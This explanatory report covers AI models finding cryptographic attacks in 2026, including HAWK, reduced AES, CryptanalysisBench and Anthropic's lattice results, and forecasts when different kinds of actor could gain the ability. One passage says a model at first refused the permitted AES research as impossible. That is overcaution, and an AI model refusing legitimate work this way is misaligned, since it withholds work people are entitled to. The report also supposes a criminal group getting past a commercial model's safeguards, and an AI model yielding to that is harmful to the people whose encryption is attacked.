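Cryptanalysis is the search for weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. Most AI hacking exploits mistakes in particular programs, which developers can fix with an update. A mathematical flaw in an encryption method affects every product that uses it, and the only remedy may be to replace the method.

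### The attacks of July 2026

One of the two targets was HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets people check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break today's most common signature schemes if anyone builds them large enough. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model found a much better attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000 in model use.

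Several copies of Mythos Preview worked together on the problem. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another then found a way to use it. The person in charge had studied theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of scheme, and mostly gave advice on organising the work.

The attack cuts the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a 67 million-fold reduction. It takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). HAWK-256 is a weakened version that the designers published as a challenge, and the larger versions are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main appeal. The designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the announcement, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum,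 though they had known about the attack since June.

The other target was a reduced version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview sped up the best known attack on seven-round AES-128 by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker would still need the victim to encrypt 2^105 (about 4 × 10^31) messages of the attacker's choosing, so nobody can carry out the attack.

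The AES attack also cost about $100,000. At first the model refused to try, treating progress on AES as impossible, and the researcher had to keep prompting it for a publishable result. The model found the attack in about a week. Two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that the HAWK attack was much more important than the AES one, which he called a small increment with only a theoretical speed gain. He found the HAWK attack worrying partly because it needed no fundamentally new mathematics, and the model had instead applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before.

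### CryptanalysisBench

Two successes are weak evidence of how reliable the skill is. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 191 schemes, most of them losing entries from NIST competitions. A model gets a scheme's source code and has to write a program that defeats the scheme when the testers choose new secret keys. Where a lucky guess could succeed, the program has to win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which guessing alone would do about 0.1% of the time.

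Practical attacks are already known for 49 of the schemes. The researchers found no practical attack for almost all of the other 142, so they tested three weakened versions of each scheme as well as the original. The models had two attempts at each task, with two hours for each attempt.

| Model | Schemes with known attacks, out of 49 | Other schemes, any version, out of 142 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 |
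| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 |
| Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 |
| Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 32 | 24 |

These scores overstate the models' skill at original cryptanalysis. The 49 known attacks are public, so a model may have remembered some of them from its training data. In the other group, the models broke 14 schemes at full strength, but only two of those breaks exploited a flaw in the design. Ten exploited bugs in the designers' code, and two exploited gaps in the written specification.

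Both real flaws were apparently new. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the same way to recover the key of SpoC, a cipher designed for small devices. Mythos 5 also found an error in the published security proof of another scheme, KINDI.

Experts had published an efficient attack on one scheme, AIMer, in May 2026, after the models' reported training data ended. That attack can recover the secret from 11 outputs. No model did so with fewer than 25, and none rediscovered the experts' method. This suggests that the models can find new attacks but do not yet consistently match the best specialists.

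When a model failed at a scheme with a known attack, it had usually found the weakness but run out of time to turn it into working code. With 16 hours instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47 of those 49 schemes, and its total in the other group rose from 61 to 75. An actor who can pay for longer runs can therefore break noticeably more schemes with the same model.

The benchmark also gives a rough estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in this field. GLM-5.2 had 32 successes, slightly more than the 30 by Opus 4.6, a closed model released about four months earlier. But the lag is probably longer for the hardest problems. On the most difficult of the weakened versions, Mythos 5 made about eight genuine breaks, and the other models made about one each.

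### The lattice results of November 30

Unreleased Claude models went further in the autumn. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. Both are NIST standards meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM is widely used, unlike HAWK. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage among the products that support or use it.

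Before the release, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had broken RSA. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Elon Musk said he had heard this "from a few people". Nobody had broken RSA, so a forecaster who started a timeline from the rumours would have given a date to a capability that did not exist.

A panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), assessed the papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

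n^(poly(k) · log n)

where n is the size of each component of the lattice, k is the number of components, and poly(k) is a quantity that grows with k. If k stays the same and n grows, the attack gets harder much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add components to become stronger, so the improvement does not apply to the way these standards actually grow.

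At the sizes people use, the new method is far slower than older attacks, which are themselves impractical. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions. Anthropic found no faster attack for ordinary computers. Its other papers strengthened the case for lattices without the special structure that makes ML-KEM efficient.

The panel expects the attack to improve soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make the real standards easier to break. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven, told iTnews that "many more breakthroughs" would have to come first. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic tried and failed to turn the result into a practical attack, though it now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices.

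### Defining the capability

"AI that can do cryptanalysis" is too vague to put a date on, because it covers several abilities that would each have their own timeline. Sonnet 5 found the SpoC attack in a two-hour test, Mythos Preview spent 60 hours on HAWK, and the November results required models that nobody outside Anthropic can use.

This timeline tracks the ability shown on HAWK. An AI system has this ability if someone who is not an expert in a scheme can use the system to find a new attack on that scheme for about $100,000 in model use. The scheme must have survived two rounds of public expert review, and the attack must run against at least a small version of it.

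The last condition excludes the AES and lattice results. It suits a misuse timeline, because a criminal needs an attack that works. It also removes most of the work of checking, which Green considers the main bottleneck in AI cryptanalysis. A researcher may need weeks to verify a theoretical attack, but anyone can run the HAWK program and see whether it recovers the key. Formal proofs that a computer can check may eventually make theoretical attacks easier to verify too. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* notes that Anthropic published the main lattice claims as proofs of this kind.

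Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June 2026, so the timeline starts then. Mythos Preview may have had the ability when Anthropic announced the model on April 7, but nobody is known to have demonstrated it by then. The public announcement on July 28 came at least four weeks after the first evidence.

### Routes to the capability

Outsiders using a commercial model nearly matched Anthropic's result at about the same time. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team attacked HAWK through different mathematics with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. qtonicquantum describes that attack as weaker and dates the draft to July 17, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement.

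In September OpenAI began opening a stronger model to paying subscribers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems. A model that is good at mathematics may not be good at cryptanalysis, and OpenAI's safeguards may block such work. GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 both refused to do Fluri and colleagues' tests, so access by this route depends on how well the safeguards work and on who is asking.

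The download route opens when a developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model. The lags measured on other skills are mostly three to seven months. A similar lag here would put the release between September 2026 and January 2027 if counted from June, or between late October and late February if counted from the July announcement.

Seven months is the better central estimate because, as AISI warned, past lags may not apply to the jump that Mythos Preview made. Developers could also withhold a capable model, so the late case uses a guess of 18 months.

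Training an equivalent system would take much longer. Scharre projected that a leading training run in 2026 would cost $1.5 billion. If that falls 13-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's direct comparison of models combined with cheaper chips, a group with $1 million has to wait

ln($1.5 billion/$1 million) / ln(13) = 2.9 years.

The wait is 2.4 years at the fastest rate used here (21-fold) and 5.4 years at the slowest (3.9-fold). So unless developers withhold their weights for years, the group will download the capability long before it can afford to train it.

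A thief could get the weights at any time. No evidence supports a particular date, so theft affects only the early date for states.

### The cost of using it

Once a system is available, the actor still has to pay for the search. The sums for someone with $10,000 are:

- 10-fold a year: ln($100,000/$10,000) / ln(10) = 1 year
- 5-fold a year: ln(10) / ln(5) = 1.4 years
- 50-fold a year: ln(10) / ln(50) = 0.6 years

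For someone with $1,000, every wait doubles, to 2, 2.9 and 1.2 years. A group with $1 million does not have to wait and could pay for ten searches at the original price.

The 5- and 10-fold rates come from Gundlach and colleagues' work on general tests, and the 50-fold rate is a fast case within Epoch AI's range for token prices. Anthropic's prices support at least the slowest of these rates. The price per token fell by just over two-thirds between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2, in eight months or less. If Mythos 5.2 needs no more tokens for the same work, the cost of that work is falling at least 5.5-fold a year.

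Open-weight models could suddenly bring the cost down. The AES search used about a billion output tokens, which would cost $125,000 at Mythos Preview's list price and $3,000 at Amazon's price for Ergo. Nobody has shown that Ergo could find such an attack, and a weaker model might need many more tokens. But if a cheap open-weight model could find one, a lone professional could afford the search on the day the model was released.

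The calculations assume that actors rent their chips. An actor who will not rent could need more than 40 gaming cards just to hold the largest open-weight models, at a cost of over $100,000.

### When each kind of actor gets access

The inputs vary a good deal in quality.

| Input | Early | Middle | Late | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | June 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Reported by Anthropic |
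| Lag before open weights | 3 months | 7 months | 18 months | Other skills for early and middle; late is a guess |
| Cost of one search at the start | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Anthropic's rounded figure, successes only |
| Yearly fall in search cost | 50-fold | 10-fold | 5-fold | General AI tests and prices |
| Training cost at the start | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Scharre's projection |
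| Yearly fall in training cost | 21-fold | 13-fold | 3.9-fold | General AI tests and chip prices |

Each actor's date is the later of when a system becomes available and when the actor can pay for the search. In the middle case, an open-weight model becomes available to a lone professional in January 2027, but the search costs more than $10,000 until June, so the professional's date is June 2027.

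| Phase | Actor class | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A second leading laboratory | July 2026 | September 2026 | April 2027 |
| 2 | State with $1 billion | June 2026 | January 2027 | October 2027 |
| 3 | Company or criminal group with $1 million | September 2026 | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 4 | Lone professional with $10,000 | January 2027 | June 2027 | December 2027 |
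| 5 | Amateur with $1,000 | August 2027 | June 2028 | April 2029 |

The dates for the second laboratory come from the GPT-5.6 attack, the release of GPT-6 Astra, and the end of the period in which Anthropic expected many rivals to reach Mythos's level. Only the attack is direct evidence, and it was weaker than Anthropic's.

The early date for a state assumes it stole the weights or secretly built its own system. In the late case, the state trains a system before anyone publishes one. The training cost falls to $1 billion in about four months, and the table adds a guess of one year for the work itself.

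States and criminal groups share a middle date because both are waiting for the same publication. A criminal group could also meet its early date by getting past the safeguards on a commercial model in September. A date that has already passed means only that a forecaster cannot rule out that someone in that class has the capability.

The budgets, taken from the RAND scale, are guesses too. A criminal group with $1 million might not risk a tenth of it on a search that could find nothing.

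### Which input moves the dates most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Change | Group with $1 million | Lone professional | Amateur |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | January 2027 | June 2027 | June 2028 |
| Ability first appeared in April 2026 | November 2026 | April 2027 | April 2028 |
| Lag of 3 months | September 2026 | June 2027 | June 2028 |
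| Lag of 18 months | December 2027 | December 2027 | June 2028 |
| Search cost falls 50-fold a year | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2027 |
| Search cost falls 5-fold a year | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2029 |
| Search cost falls 2.3-fold a year | January 2027 | March 2029 | December 2031 |
| Only one search in five succeeds | January 2027 | February 2028 | February 2029 |
| Training is the only route | April 2029 | February 2031 | December 2031 |

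Whether anyone publishes a capable model matters most for groups and lone professionals. If every developer withheld such models, no one stole them and no safeguards failed, a group with $1 million would wait more than two years longer. For an amateur, the yearly fall in search cost can matter just as much: at Zhu's rate of 2.3-fold a year, the date moves back by three and a half years.

The exact lag before open weights appear doesn't matter for amateurs, who can't afford the search until well after that. Defenders should therefore watch for new open-weight models if they are worried about criminal groups, and the price of the search if they are worried about amateurs.

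Counting failed searches could raise the estimated cost. Anthropic's $100,000 covers one successful project, but the company has also searched other ciphers and found only small improvements in some of them. If one search in five succeeds, the expected cost of a success is $500,000, and the individuals' dates become eight months later.

### Evidence that would change the timeline

The starting date would move earlier if someone found a HAWK-like attack with a model released before Mythos Preview. Repeating the HAWK attack would be poor evidence, because the method is now public and newer models may have trained on it. The same problem affects tests of open-weight models. A fair test needs a scheme whose weakness nobody has published, or one published after the model's training data ends, as with AIMer.

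If an open-weight model passed such a test, the actual lag could replace the estimate. An open-weight model that scored close to Mythos 5 on the harder of Fluri and colleagues' weakened schemes would be a useful earlier warning. The lag should grow if more developers remove security material from training or limit access to their best models. It would matter much less if evidence showed that ordinary customers can get commercial models to do this work, because they would not have to wait for open weights.

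A laboratory could measure how fast the search cost falls by repeating the same kind of search every few months and recording the least it had to spend. Each search would need a new scheme of about the same difficulty. CIRG has asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each. Those records would also show how often searches fail, which is probably the number in the timeline we know least about.

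A confirmed theft of weights would bring the date forward for whoever had them, and a public leak would do the same for everyone who could pay for the search. Training costs would matter again only if open-weight developers stopped publishing their strongest models.

### Access does not break a deployed system

Someone who gets this capability in 2027 may still be unable to read encrypted messages, because the system can only find a practical flaw if one exists. The attack on HAWK, a candidate that nobody had deployed, runs only against a small version. AES has been a standard for 25 years and has withstood attempts to break it.

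The chance of finding a flaw also depends on the kind of encryption. Green expects ciphers like AES to hold up well, because their designers designed them to be messy and hard to untangle. Public-key methods, such as RSA and ML-KEM, depend on a few neatly structured mathematical problems. Green thinks too few people have studied those problems for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist, so AI is more likely to make progress there.

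A practical attack on a deployed method would change the timeline, because only one actor would have to find it. Anthropic spent about $100,000 on the HAWK attack, but anyone with the published program can run it in about 355 core-hours. If someone published a similar attack on RSA, amateurs could run it without waiting until 2028 for an AI system that could discover it. Chris Peikert, a member of CIRG, told Metz that an attack on RSA that today's computers could carry out would be "very, very serious".

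Replacing a broken method would take years. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US agencies have until the end of 2030 to protect their most important systems with new methods of agreeing on keys, and until the end of 2031 to adopt new signatures. The target for most remaining systems is 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to move high-priority systems by 2031 and finish by 2035, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. In the middle case, even amateurs have the capability two and a half years before the earliest US deadline.

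The lattice results have not changed the advice to switch. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reports that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI joined the NSA in urging a fast move to the new methods. A quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources than the November attack needs. But organisations could also have to replace the new methods later, so CIRG recommends building systems that can switch methods quickly. It also encourages combining methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker who finds a flaw in one still has to break the other.
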